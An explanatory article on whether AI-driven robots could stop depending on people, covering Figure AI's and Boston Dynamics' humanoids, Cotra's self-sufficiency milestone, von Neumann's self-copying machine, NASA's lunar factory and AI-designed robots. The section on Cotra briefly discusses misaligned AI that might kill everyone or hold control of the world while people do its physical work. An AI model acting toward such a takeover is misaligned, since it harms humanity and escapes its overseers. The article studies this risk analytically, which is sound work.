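# How AI-driven robots depend on people for design, assembly and repair, and whether that could end

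## What does it mean for robots to depend on people?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response to them. Engineers program every movement of older industrial robots in advance, so an arm on a car assembly line repeats the same weld at the same spot and fails if the part arrives out of place. In AI-driven robots, a neural network that engineers have trained on recordings of movement turns camera images into joint movements as the scene changes. Many of the newest are humanoids, with two arms, two legs and roughly human proportions, which companies such as Figure AI and Boston Dynamics build for factories and warehouses.

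People design these robots, make most of their parts, assemble them and repair them. Engineers have long asked whether machines could take over that work and so multiply without human help. The question is now also part of the debate on the risks of advanced AI.

### Two kinds of autonomy

When companies advertise a robot as autonomous, they mean that it does a task without an operator. Human workers may still have made nearly all of its parts. To exist without people, robots would have to be powered, repaired and replaced by new robots, all without human help.

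Figure 03, the current model from Figure AI, is such a robot. On 13 May 2026, the company livestreamed a group of them sorting small packages for eight hours, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). Each robot had to find a package's barcode, pick the package up and lay it barcode-down on a conveyor, using only camera images, and all the control software ran on computers inside the robots. The company then continued the broadcast, which Human Progress says ended after 200 hours and nearly 250,000 packages, without a hardware failure. That is about one package every 2.9 seconds, compared with the roughly three seconds that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, says a person takes.

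The job was easier than real warehouse work. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that an investor, Jesse Coors-Blankenship, pointed out that the conveyor was a large loop, so the same packages kept coming round. Some viewers suspected a hidden operator. Adcock denied it, and Fox News attributes the claim of no human control to the company. In most robot demonstrations, engineers have tuned the machines to one task in one setting, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, advises against assuming that the skill carries over to another task unless the demonstration shows it.

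Even if everything Figure claims about the run is true, the robots used hardware that people had designed and worked in a hall that people had set up. Atlas, the humanoid that Boston Dynamics (2026) put into production in January, does a little more to look after itself. The company says that it walks to a charging station when its power runs low, swaps its own batteries and goes back to work. But somebody else still has to make those batteries, Boston Dynamics builds the robot at its headquarters, and Hyundai Mobis, a car-parts maker, is to supply the motors and mechanisms for its joints.

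### The parts of a robot, and how people steer one

An actuator is the motor and mechanism that move a robot's joint. Humanoids need many of them; Figure's supply plans allow for about 30 per robot. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so most joints driven by one also need a reducer, a precision gearbox that lowers the speed and raises the force. With a ratio of 100 to 1, for instance, the joint turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed with nearly a hundred times its turning force, the rest being lost to friction.

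The movements depend on information from sensors. Figure 03 has cameras in its head and palms, and a touch sensor in each fingertip that can detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. A battery pack powers the machine, and its onboard computer uses graphics processors, the kind of chip on which most neural networks run. The control software has several layers that work at different speeds. In Figure's system, Helix, the top layer interprets the scene and any spoken or written instruction seven to nine times a second and sets the next goal. A faster layer turns that goal into joint commands 200 times a second. In Helix-02, the version used in Figure 03, the company added a bottom layer that handles balance and walking. Engineers trained this layer on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, and it replaced over 109,000 lines of handwritten code.

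A person can also take the place of this software by controlling the robot's movements from a distance, which is called teleoperation. WBUR (2026) reported that when Atlas made its public debut in Las Vegas in January 2026, it got up from the floor, walked fluidly around the stage and waved to the crowd while an engineer nearby piloted it remotely. Boston Dynamics offers three ways to control the product, which are teleoperation, an autonomous mode and steering by tablet. Viewers therefore cannot tell much about a robot's autonomy from a video of it at work unless they know who or what was controlling it.

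People also teach robots by teleoperating them. According to Tech Times, the original Helix learned from about 500 hours of demonstrations in which human operators moved the robots through the work. When Figure later adapted the software to packages, eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations were enough to produce a usable skill. A new task may therefore require little human teaching, but a robot that sorts packages alone still depends on that teaching.

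### From drawing board to scrap

Figure AI has published enough about Figure 03 and its predecessor, Figure 02, to trace a humanoid robot's whole life cycle. Nearly all of this information comes from the company itself, which has an incentive to emphasize automation and play down breakdowns. Its statements about human work are therefore more believable than the rest of its account.

Robots depend on people first for their design. According to Figure's *BotQ*, a description of the company's factory and its plans, engineers had to design almost the entire robot from scratch, including actuators, motors, sensors, battery pack and electronics, because no mature industry supplies ready-made modules for humanoids. For Figure 03, they began by timing every process in the manufacture of Figure 02. They found that assembly took a long time mainly because of the number of parts and how the factory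 made them. The engineers combined parts where they could and gave up much of the slow machining of metal blocks. Some parts that had spent over a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine now come out of a steel mould in under 20 seconds.

Figure buys many of the robot's materials and parts from other firms, including more than three dozen kinds of component. Many of these components require specialised processes, such as motor winding or making flexible screens, so Figure employs supply managers to find firms with the necessary expertise. By May 2026 it had qualified hundreds of suppliers, whose parts must pass inspection before they enter the factory. These firms have their own suppliers, in a chain that goes back to mines.

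Manufacturing engineers divide the assembly into stations, select the tools, design the fixtures that hold the parts and work out how to test each part during the build. They also choose what to automate. A machine greases the motor gearboxes because it controls the position and amount better than a worker with a grease gun, and a robot scans and tests the battery cells because it is much faster. Figure's factory has over 150 networked workstations and more than 50 inspection points. Every finished robot undergoes more than 80 tests, including thousands of cycles of squatting and jogging. A little over 80% of robots pass at the end of the line at the first attempt, and the rest need further work. Figure does not say how many people work at the stations, so it is unclear from its account how much of the assembly is manual.

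A new robot then needs installing. Figure 02's first factory job was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them, with a tolerance of five millimetres, on a fixture for other robots to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* says staff built calibration tools to make every robot perform alike, then tested the robots at the plant before putting them on the active line. They set a limit of 84 seconds per cycle and aimed for correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles. They also counted how often a person had to pause or reset the robot. The target was zero per shift, but the company does not state the actual number. BMW Group confirms the outline and says the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months.

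Some of this work returns when the task changes. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes the newer model, Figure 03, in another hall of the same plant, where it picks parts out of containers, places them in the correct slots for the assembly line and pulls a heavy cart. The parts lie at different angles and partly hide one another, so the robot cannot repeat a fixed series of movements. Figure presents this as a first demonstration of the job, and Figure 02's daily shifts do not show that Figure 03 can do it every day.

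Robots wear out and break. Figure 02 ran for more than 1,250 hours at BMW, and the part that failed most often was the forearm, where motors and electronics are packed into a small, hot space. In response, Figure's engineers removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist of Figure 03 and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. The company has since set up recall procedures and a field service system for robots at its own site, at customers' premises and in homes. Diagnostic programs can trace a fault to its cause within minutes, and fallback routines can keep a robot working despite a minor fault, but neither can replace a broken motor.

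Retiring Figure 02 also took a lot of human work. By September 2026, Figure no longer wanted to maintain the old fleet, and it wanted to keep the robots' custom-built hardware away from competitors. Taking the robots apart would have occupied the technical staff for so long that it delayed the next model, Figure 04, according to Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026). So the company had most of the fleet jump into molten steel at a foundry in Imatra, Finland, for a film with Arnold Schwarzenegger. The robots jumped autonomously, but people had trained them for it at the company's campus, shipped them to Finland and found a foundry willing to take lithium-ion batteries into its furnace. The melt produced metal bars, which the company is having machined into souvenirs, but no reusable actuators. A population of robots that had to build its own successors would probably need to salvage parts from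 its old machines instead of melting them down.

### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

Figure 03 clearly depends on people, but it is harder to say what would count as the end of that dependence. Ajeya Cotra proposed a standard in *Self-sufficient AI* on 5 January 2026. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and she wanted a milestone more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", a term that people apply to very different machines.

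Cotra's definition covers AI systems and the physical infrastructure behind them: the chips they run on, the industries that make and power those chips, and robots that can build and maintain those industries. This whole system is self-sufficient if the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died. Cotra uses "indefinitely" to mean until they approach hard physical limits. Because the deaths are sudden, the AIs would have to start with whatever robots, spare parts and power stations existed that day. No single robot has to pass the test, just as no single person could mine ore, smelt it and build a power station. Figure 03 robots might keep sorting packages until the electricity ran out, but nobody would be left to run the grid or repair the robots' forearms.

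To meet the definition, an AI population must both keep itself running and grow. To keep running on today's kind of hardware, the AIs would have to direct large numbers of robots to maintain the power supply, chips and buildings, and eventually to replace them all as they wore out. The population could at first grow through software alone, by compressing the AIs into smaller models so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power sources. This requires what engineers call full closure, the ability of a system of machines to make everything it is made of. To grow by many orders of magnitude, the AIs would also have to invent substitutes for materials that ran short, and they might have to deal with heat or pollution from their own industry.

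Cotra's test considers what people have deployed as well as what AI can do. If an AI system could run every power station through robots, but humans had kept that work for themselves and then all died, the AI might be unable to build and deploy the robots quickly enough to save the grid, although it might also find a creative solution. This system may well fail Cotra's test, even though it could pass one that measured only ability. Cotra considers it an advantage that her test reflects business decisions as well as what machines can do, though one could object to mixing the two. She expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip factory equipment to hurry to automate their own work once AI can do it. She thinks anyone who expects otherwise has a real disagreement with her about the future of AI, and that a good milestone should expose it.

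In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra sets a standard that rules out any human labour, mental or physical. Lee observes that for many tasks a robot may do 99% of the work and still need a person on the spot for the last 1%. An economy like this would look almost wholly automated but could still stop if the people disappeared. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people do odd jobs throughout the system and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. She and Lee disagree widely about when AI might meet the standard, but they agree on what meeting it would require.

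This milestone matters to the study of catastrophic risk because an AI would have to be self-sufficient to outlive humanity. Some researchers fear that misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with people's, might one day kill everyone. An AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would also end itself, since the power stations and chip factories it relied on would fail with nobody to maintain them. But not every kind of AI takeover requires self-sufficiency, which limits how far dependence alone could protect people. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold lasting control of the world while people still did key physical work for them.

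## What would machines need in order to copy themselves?

Machines that passed Cotra's test would have to build their own successors. The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study seriously what a machine needs in order to copy itself, and by the early 1950s he had described one that could do so in principle. In 1980 a team working for NASA sketched a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. Engineers have since built small robots that assemble copies of themselves, but only from parts that people had made.

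### Von Neumann's constructor

People have long argued that no machine could copy itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which reports on a 1980 study, lists their usual reasons. One is that a machine can make only things simpler than itself, as a factory can make cars but cars can't make a factory. Another is that a machine would need a full description of itself to work from. Because the description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

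Von Neumann avoided the endless descriptions by putting the instructions on a tape that the machine first follows and then copies. The machine moves about in a "sea" of loose spare parts. With its arm, it picks up one part after another, throwing each back until it finds the kind the tape specifies. It finds the next part in the same way and joins the two as the tape directs. It continues until it has built a duplicate of its own body with a blank tape inside. Then it copies its own tape, mark by mark, onto the blank one. The last instruction switches the new machine on.

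The tape only has to describe the machine's body, not the tape, because the machine can copy the tape's marks without interpreting them. Living cells do something very similar when they read their DNA to make proteins and, in a separate process, copy it for the new cell.

Von Neumann concluded that a self-copying machine should have four properties:

- Logical universality: it can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can, so that it can follow complex instructions.
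- Construction capability: it can handle the same sorts of matter, energy and information as it consists of.
- Constructional universality: from a limited number of kinds of part, with an unlimited supply of each, it can build any finite machine that those parts can form.
- Self-reproduction: the machine itself consists of those parts, so it is one of the things it can build once it has its own description.

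The last property follows from the others, because a constructor that can build everything its parts allow can build another constructor. This also refutes the claim that machines can make only simpler machines.

He described the machine in the sea of parts only informally. His mathematical proof concerns a different model, an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. A pattern of active squares extends an arm into an empty region and sets the squares there one by one until they form a copy of the pattern. One estimate put the smallest such pattern at around 100,000 squares, with a program of about a million bits. The proof shows that self-copying is logically possible, but it has little bearing on engineering, since nothing on the grid has weight, wears out or has to be mined.

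Both models also assume that the machine's materials are already available. The sea contains exactly the finished parts that the machine needs. Von Neumann pointed out that anyone could make the problem trivial by choosing parts that were complicated enough.

### Modules or raw material?

NASA's team illustrated the point with a row of dormant industrial robot arms, each missing only a fuse. A working arm takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up. There are now two working robots, so in a sense the robot has reproduced. But nearly all the difficulty lay in making the dormant arm, which somebody else had already done. At the other extreme, the team imagined a machine that could copy itself from a hot gas of random atoms.

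Real systems fall somewhere in between, and the team proposed measuring each one's difficulty by the length of the shortest program that could do the copying. Fitting a fuse takes only a program long enough to find a fuse and a socket. The team estimated that a factory starting from lunar soil would need up to about a trillion bits, a million times as many as von Neumann's grid pattern. A machine that starts from raw material needs a longer program because it must create all the structure that finished modules already have.

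The team recommended a four-phase development programme based on the same idea. In Phase A, a robot arm builds a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies, copies its program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate must then build another to prove that it has inherited the ability. Phase B adds parts for other useful products. In Phase C, the robot receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots. It now needs machine tools to shape the parts, and it must make the parts for those tools too, because they belong to the system. In Phase D, it receives only ore and soil, and has to extract every element, mix every alloy and prepare every process chemical that the whole system uses. The team expected each of the last two phases to be much harder than the one before.

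Laboratory robots have done versions of Phase A. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University with what appear to be the first mobile self-replicating robots made of LEGO, built between 2001 and 2003. Chirikjian and his student Jackrit Suthakorn defined self-replication as assembling "a functional robot from passive components". They required the result to be an exact copy of the assembler but set no limit on how complicated the components could be. The LEGO robots started with ready-made motors and controllers, and in 2007 the group presented a robot that copied itself from seven complete subsystems.

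Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University made their 2005 self-copying robot from identical cubes. Each cube could swivel about its diagonal and had its own motor, electromagnets to grip its neighbours and a processor that held the program. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up more cubes one at a time and stacked them into a second tower that could do the same. People had built the cubes and put each new one where the robot could reach it. The program only had to specify where each cube should go, so the robot could finish a copy in a few minutes.

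RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started to develop at the University of Bath in 2005, can make parts, which the cubes could not. It prints many of its own plastic parts from a reel of plastic, so it does some of the work of Phase C. Its builders still buy the motors, electronics, metal rods and screws, and they put the new printer together by hand because RepRap, unlike the cubes, cannot assemble a copy.

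In 2025 Lipson, by then at Columbia University, and his colleagues demonstrated robots that grow and repair themselves by taking modules from their surroundings or from other robots. Each module is a bar with magnetic ends that already contains motors, a battery and electronics. The ability to reuse modules from other robots would be useful in a population that had to salvage its old machines, but these robots are no closer than the cubes to making a motor.

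### Matter, energy and information

None of these systems can make everything it is made of, so none has full closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981) divided closure into three requirements in a paper on the lunar factory. A system has matter closure if it can handle materials in every way needed to build itself. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power in a usable form. It has information closure if it can command and control every process involved. A lunar factory that people steered from Earth could have matter and energy closure without information closure.

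A system with full closure can still take in sunlight and ore, as long as its machines collect them without help. A machine that exchanged nothing with its surroundings could not copy itself without breaking the laws of thermodynamics.

A factory could meet the requirements on paper and still fail in practice, so Freitas and Zachary added three tests: whether the system can make every part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. Robots that have made each part once have passed only the first test, which is the easiest. For example, suppose a factory has to produce humanoids with about 30 actuators apiece. It passes the first test for actuators if it can make one at all. It fails the second if it runs out of magnets after making 20. It fails the third if it has magnets for thousands of actuators but its own robots wear out actuators faster than it can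 replace them.

NASA's team worked out a procedure for designing a closed factory. Engineers start with a draft design and ask whether the system can assemble all its machines, shape all their parts, extract all the materials and mine all the minerals. They also ask whether it can transport, check, store, repair, control and power everything. If the system cannot do something, they add a machine that can. If it is only too slow, they can either add a machine or accept a longer copying time. Each new machine has parts of its own, which may create new gaps, so the engineers repeat the questions until nothing is missing. They then remove any machines that the system does not need. The team admitted that the procedure was cumbersome.

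### Does the list of parts ever end?

If every added machine needs parts that need further machines, the design might never close. Suppose that a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part and that making each kind calls for m new kinds on average, counting only parts that are not already on the list. The first round adds 1,000m kinds. Those need 1,000m² more, and so on, so the total is

1,000 × (1 + m + m² + m³ + …) = 1,000/(1 − m), if m is less than 1.

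At m = 0.5 the additions are 500, then 250, then 125, and the list levels off at 2,000 kinds. At m = 0.9 it levels off at 10,000, and at m = 0.99 at 100,000. At m = 1 every round adds another 1,000, so the list never stops growing. The size of a closed factory therefore depends heavily on how often new machines can share parts with old ones. Standard screws, motors and bearings lower m, while a machine that is used in only one process and needs its own special parts raises it.

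There is good reason to think the list of machines needed is finite. Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, who designed one of the self-copying factories that NASA's team considered, imagined taking apart every machine in the world. This would leave a huge but finite number of parts, many of them identical, which could be made with a finite number of operations. One lathe can make many kinds of shaft, so the number of machines needed to perform those operations is smaller still, and the world's industry already has all of them.

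The industrial economy makes all its own machines, but people do the work that the machines can't. It therefore demonstrates matter closure only for machines and people together. It also doesn't show that a small system could be closed. Freitas and Zachary acknowledged that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

### Vitamin parts and the last few per cent

A system without full closure can import the parts it cannot make. Engineers call these imports vitamin parts, after the nutrients an organism needs in small amounts but cannot produce. NASA's report cites studies from around 1980 that found space manufacturing could reach 90–96% closure, with the remaining 4–10% of the material coming from Earth. The imports would probably be light parts that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

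The factories in these studies did not copy themselves, so the 96% figure does not measure how close anyone has come to a self-copying machine. Counting by mass also understates the gap, because a computer chip weighs very little but a robot cannot work without one, and the equipment that makes chips is among the most complicated in industry.

Even so, machines with high closure by mass can build a lot from a small supply of imports. Each ton of imports supports ten tons of new machinery at 90% closure, 25 tons at 96%, and 100 tons at 99%. But the imports have to grow as fast as the machines do, and the copying stops if the shipments stop. Somebody could even deliberately withhold a part the machines can't make, to keep them dependent on people.

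The last few per cent are expensive even when the only question is whether the chemical elements are there. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. For a single element, the ratio is

R = O/(E × I),

where O is the element's share of the product, I its share of the soil and E the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which they took to be 93%. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a machine that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. If the machine contained 1% copper, it would need about 750 kilograms of soil for that alone. A factory that extracts everything it wants from the same soil has to process enough to satisfy its scarcest element.

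The study compared three mixes of elements. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output to reach full closure. A simpler mix of 28 elements would need 1,631 kilograms, and the lunar factory's own design, with 18 elements, would need 45. All three passed 90% closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms. For full closure, a 100-ton factory would require digging up nearly 300,000 tons of soil with the first mix and 4,500 tons with the last.

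Designers can therefore make closure much easier to achieve by giving up rare materials, with some loss of performance. The calculation covers only raw atoms, though. Silicon makes up about a fifth of the lunar soil, but a factory that has extracted it still has to make it into a working chip.

### A factory for the Moon

The 18-element recipe belonged to the factory that NASA's team described in most detail, the Lunar Manufacturing Facility. It would start from a 100-ton "seed" delivered by rocket, roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the surface. No people would go with it. The design has eight subsystems:

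- A network of radio beacons lets the mobile robots find their position.
- Five paving robots melt soil with concentrated sunlight to lay a floor of basalt slabs.
- Mining robots, modelled on front loaders, dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and put the waste back as landfill.
- A chemical sector separates the soil into minerals and extracts the elements with acid.
- A fabrication sector casts parts in metal or basalt and finishes the precise ones with lasers. It also makes the electronics.
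- An assembly sector stores the parts, fits them together and inspects the results. Its mobile robots install new machines and repair old ones.
- A central computer, partly underground for protection from radiation, controls everything.
- A canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the floor supplies the power.

The robots would need a year to lay the floor and unpack the seed into a disc 120 metres across. After that, the factory would make 100 tons of its own components per working year, enough for one copy. It could grow outwards by adding them to its rim, or send a new seed to another site.

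The team chose the 100 tons and the one year as trial values rather than deriving them from the design. It then estimated that a factory of that size and speed would need between 63 and 146 tons of machinery. The estimates for the fabrication sector, which has to make nearly every part, vary much more, from 137 kilograms to more than 20 tons. The team called its numbers crude and presented the design as a proof of principle. With the weight of the fabrication sector uncertain by a factor of more than 100, the design has not yet passed the first test of closure, let alone the other two.

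The team also allowed for human help, noting that workers on Earth could steer the factory by teleoperation, or that people could live in it and help it reproduce. It regarded an industrial country as already being a self-replicating system of humans and machines. At about the same time, Japan's FANUC was preparing to open a plant where robots would make robots under human supervisors.

### Checking the growth figures

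Once such a factory had copied itself, both factories could make copies. NASA's team calculated the output in two ways. One of them assumes simple doubling, in which each unit builds a replica of itself in one working year. If T is the number of working years and N the number of units, then T = 1 + log₂N, where the 1 is the year of unpacking. After ten working years there are 2⁹ = 512 units, which together make 51,200 tons a year.

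In the faster version, all the units cooperate on each new one. Two units finish the next in half a year and three in a third of a year, so the team wrote the total time in years as T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. After 10 years, this gives 12,367 units and about 1.2 million tons a year.

| Working years | Calendar years | Simple doubling, tons a year | Full cooperation, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
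| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 15 | 30 | 1,638,400 | 183,542,600 |
| 18 | 36 | 13,107,200 | 3,686,551,700 |

These figures need some corrections. The report's text puts output at about a million tons a year "in just 10 years", but its table shows that ten working years take 20 calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory is idle during the long lunar night. The text also puts output above 4 billion tons after 18 years, while the table lists 3.7 billion.

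The NASA report and the web draft of Freitas and Zachary's paper both give the wrong formula for productivity, P = 100 × log₂N tons a year. For 512 units, this works out to 900 tons, but the table lists 51,200. If each unit makes 100 tons a year, the formula should be P = 100 × N, which matches the whole table.

The cooperative version also appears to leave out a year. One unit alone needs a year to build the second, and the seed needs a year before that to unpack. With both years included, ten working years give about 4,550 units and 455,000 tons a year, which is a little over a third of the published figure but still nine times the output of simple doubling.

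These corrections do not change the general shape of the curve, which assumes that a unit can copy itself in a year and that nothing gets in its way. The team recognised that crowding could get in the way. On a flat surface, units soon have neighbours on every side, and unless the factory keeps channels open for materials, growth slows from doubling to the rate at which the outer edge can expand. The calculation also leaves out breakdowns, which the study had no operating record to estimate. A factory that spent half its output on replacing broken machines would grow far more slowly.

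### Starting below closure

A seed that can already make everything is heavy and hard to design, largely because of the electronics. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Philip Metzger, Muscatello and two colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed starting with a much smaller set of machines that cannot copy itself and letting it develop towards closure. They compared the process to landing equipment that builds machines of 1700s quality, then advancing through the 1800s and 1900s to the present. This should go faster than the historical development did because people on Earth already know the technology and can send whatever is missing.

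The first generation weighs about 7.7 tons. It has a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots for assembly. People on Earth control the robots, and the signal takes about 2.5 seconds to go to the Moon and back. The operator works in a simulated copy of the site, and the robot imitates what the operator does there.

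The second generation of machines is worse than the first. Each machine weighs 2.5 times as much as the original because the only alloys available are crude and the parts have to be thicker. The electronics still come from Earth. Third-generation machines weigh only 1.5 times as much as the originals, and the lunar factories make circuit boards and casings but import the chips. The fourth generation builds dust-free laboratories and lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and uses chips from Earth to run them. The fifth makes its own chips, which are less dense than those from Earth but good enough. The planned local share of electronics rises from 90% in the third generation to 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth.

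Metzger and colleagues tested the plan in a spreadsheet that balanced materials, energy and production time. They assumed printers that make half a kilogram an hour and a new generation every two years. Under those assumptions, a total of 41 tons sent from Earth would yield up to 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots. At half that production rate, launches would total 12 tons but yield only 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoids. They estimated that the whole period would last about 20 years.

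The model also shows why the vitamins cannot be imported for ever. When Metzger and colleagues assumed that lunar industry never made its own chips, the mass of chips from Earth grew exponentially along with everything else, and within a few decades launching them became too expensive. On Earth, transport would cost much less, but a growing population of robots would still need a growing supply of chips.

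Copying speed depended mainly on the ratio of the equipment's weight to the rate at which it could make parts. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, far below the half kilogram used in the main model. At the commercial rate, each generation of equipment could take up to ten years to make the next, while machines broke down and operators' wages added up. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because they have to be copied too. The proposed remedy was to print moulds, cast the parts in metal as ordinary factories do, and have robots finish them. Sunlight also mattered, since cutting the working time from 70% to 40% of each lunar month shrank the final industry to less than a tenth of its size.

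Metzger and colleagues assumed in their spreadsheet that the hardest steps would be possible. For example, they had robots assembling lithography machines because they expected a couple of decades of progress to make robots as good at it as human workers. They left out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the robots from Earth, and described their assessment as very rough. In their slower scenario, the mass of equipment stays around 100 tons before growing rapidly. They saw this as support for their work because NASA's seed had the same mass. But the match provides little support, since the NASA team had picked its figure as a trial value and the plateau results from a production rate that Metzger and colleagues chose.

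Starting small is a more convincing engineering strategy than landing a finished seed, because engineers can learn from each generation what the next one lacks before anyone has to build it. But the robots would still depend on people for most of the process. Chips would come from Earth until the fifth generation, and people would still supervise the robots after that. Even the sixth generation, which would make all its own parts, is planned to have only "nearly full autonomy", so it would reach matter closure before it could do without human direction.

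## Can AI design a robot without human engineers?

Robots that improved from one generation to the next, like the machines in the lunar plan, would need new designs as well as new parts. Design looks like the easiest human work to hand over to AI, because engineers do most of it at a computer and AI systems can already write software. By late 2026, AI systems could design small robots that crossed real obstacle courses, but people still chose the tasks and built and tested every robot.

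### The steps of robot design

Engineers repeat most design steps many times. For example, a heavier motor may need a stronger arm, which may then need a more powerful motor. The table compares what AI did in recent projects with what people still do.

| Step | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Turns a short request into measurable requirements | Decide what the robot is for and which parts, costs and risks are acceptable |
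| Body plan | Designs small machines, mostly for a single task | Design commercial robots such as Figure 03 |
| Motors and materials | Picks finished parts from a list and shapes plastic ones for 3D printing | Develop new actuators and choose materials that will last |
| Electronics | Answers questions about circuit boards and lays out some circuits | Design complete boards and check them on real hardware |
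| Control software | Learns movements from data and writes simple motor programs | Collect the data and set up the training |
| Testing | Runs simulations and diagnoses failures from video | Build prototypes, run them and measure their parts |
| Production process | Very little so far | Choose tools, fixtures and the order of assembly |

### Evolutionary search

Hod Lipson, whose group later built the self-copying cubes, had a computer design robots by imitating evolution. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), he and Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University allowed their program to use only bars with ball joints, actuators that change a bar's length, and artificial neurons to drive the actuators. The robots had no sensors. The program started with 200 empty robots and then repeated four steps:

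1. Pick a robot, favouring those that travel furthest.
2. Copy it with at least one random change, such as a longer bar, an extra neuron or a new link between a neuron and a bar.
3. Simulate the copy and measure how far it moves in a fixed time.
4. Put the copy into the population in place of another robot.

Usually nothing moved for the first several tens of generations, because a robot needs at least a bar, an actuator and a neuron with a changing signal to move. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations and took about 100,000 simulations. The resulting robots typically had around 20 building blocks.

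Lipson and Pollack built three of the designs. Software turned each one into a solid shape, using joints and motor mounts that people had designed, and a commercial 3D printer produced the body in one piece in 12 to 22 hours. The researchers then snapped in standard motors by hand. One robot travelled 38.4 centimetres, after correction for its smaller scale, compared with 38.5 in simulation. The other two covered 22.5 centimetres instead of 59.6, and 23.4 instead of 85.1, mainly because their limbs slipped on the floor.

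Lipson and Pollack called the whole system "a primitive replicating robot", but it had very little closure because it made neither the motors nor the printer, and its robots could only crawl.

### Following the gradient

Evolutionary search mostly tests designs that turn out to be useless. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of attempts to ten by using a differentiable simulator, which calculates how fast a robot moves and how a small change in each part of the design would affect its speed.

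The robot was a flat, rectangular piece of soft material, which the simulator treated as up to 2,816 elastic particles. Its design consisted of 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle. The program could move and resize the holes, but could only move the muscles, so it had 320 numbers to adjust. In its simplest form, the rule for adjusting each number x is

new x = x + η × ∂v/∂x,

where v is the robot's forward speed and η sets the size of the step. The derivative ∂v/∂x is positive if increasing x would make the robot faster and negative if it would make it slower. The program obtained all the derivatives by working backwards through a single simulation. If it had tested each number separately, it would have needed hundreds of simulations for every step.

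Nine such steps turned a random design that barely moved into a robot that travelled half its body length per second. The whole process took less than 30 seconds on a laptop. Runs from 100 random designs produced robots that averaged 0.45 body lengths per second and consistently had legs. The average fell to 0.31 when the program could change only the shape and to 0.08 when it could change only the muscles.

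Construction took much longer. The researchers 3D-printed moulds, filled them with silicone, left it to cure for 75 minutes, trimmed the two halves with scissors and a scalpel, and glued them together. An external valve pumped air in and out of the robot's muscles. The researchers also covered the floor with cornstarch to match the friction in the simulator, and put up rails to keep the robot on a straight path. In repeated one-minute runs, the robot moved significantly further than one they had built from the random starting design. The comparison shows that the design was still an improvement when built, but not that the real robot was as fast as the simulated one.

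Following the gradient only finds improvements close to the starting point, so the program can miss a much better design elsewhere. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) raised this objection to earlier gradient methods. Its program kept a population of 10,000 robots and removed the worst performers. The paper still described automatic robot design as in its infancy. Matthews and colleagues had improved only speed. They considered improving reliability, safety and energy efficiency as well as speed an unsolved problem, and doubted that the method would easily extend to metal parts or rotary motors, which most commercial robots need.

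### Language models as designers

A language model starts with some engineering knowledge from its training. It writes a design as code or as a list of parts. When it works as an agent, it can also run a simulator, read the results and revise the design.

In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to robots with flexible, jointed bodies that bend when motors pull on tendons. One agent proposed several concepts, and another wrote each as a simulator file that specified the shapes, joints, tendons and actuators. Software then tested whether the robot was stable and could move, a third agent criticised the design, and it went back for up to eight rounds of changes. All the agents ran on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025. When the researchers asked the same model for a complete design in one go, almost none of the files worked.

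The researchers generated 15 designs for each of 14 tasks. Each design cost $0.73 on average and took just under nine minutes. About 27% of the designs succeeded in simulation after further training to control the robots. The designs did well at pushing a button but rarely opened drawers, and none could brush a wall with controlled force. The researchers picked three successful designs, 3D-printed them and assembled them. These robots did their tasks in a similar way to the simulated ones, but the researchers compared them only visually, and three hand-picked successes are weak evidence of how the other designs would have done.

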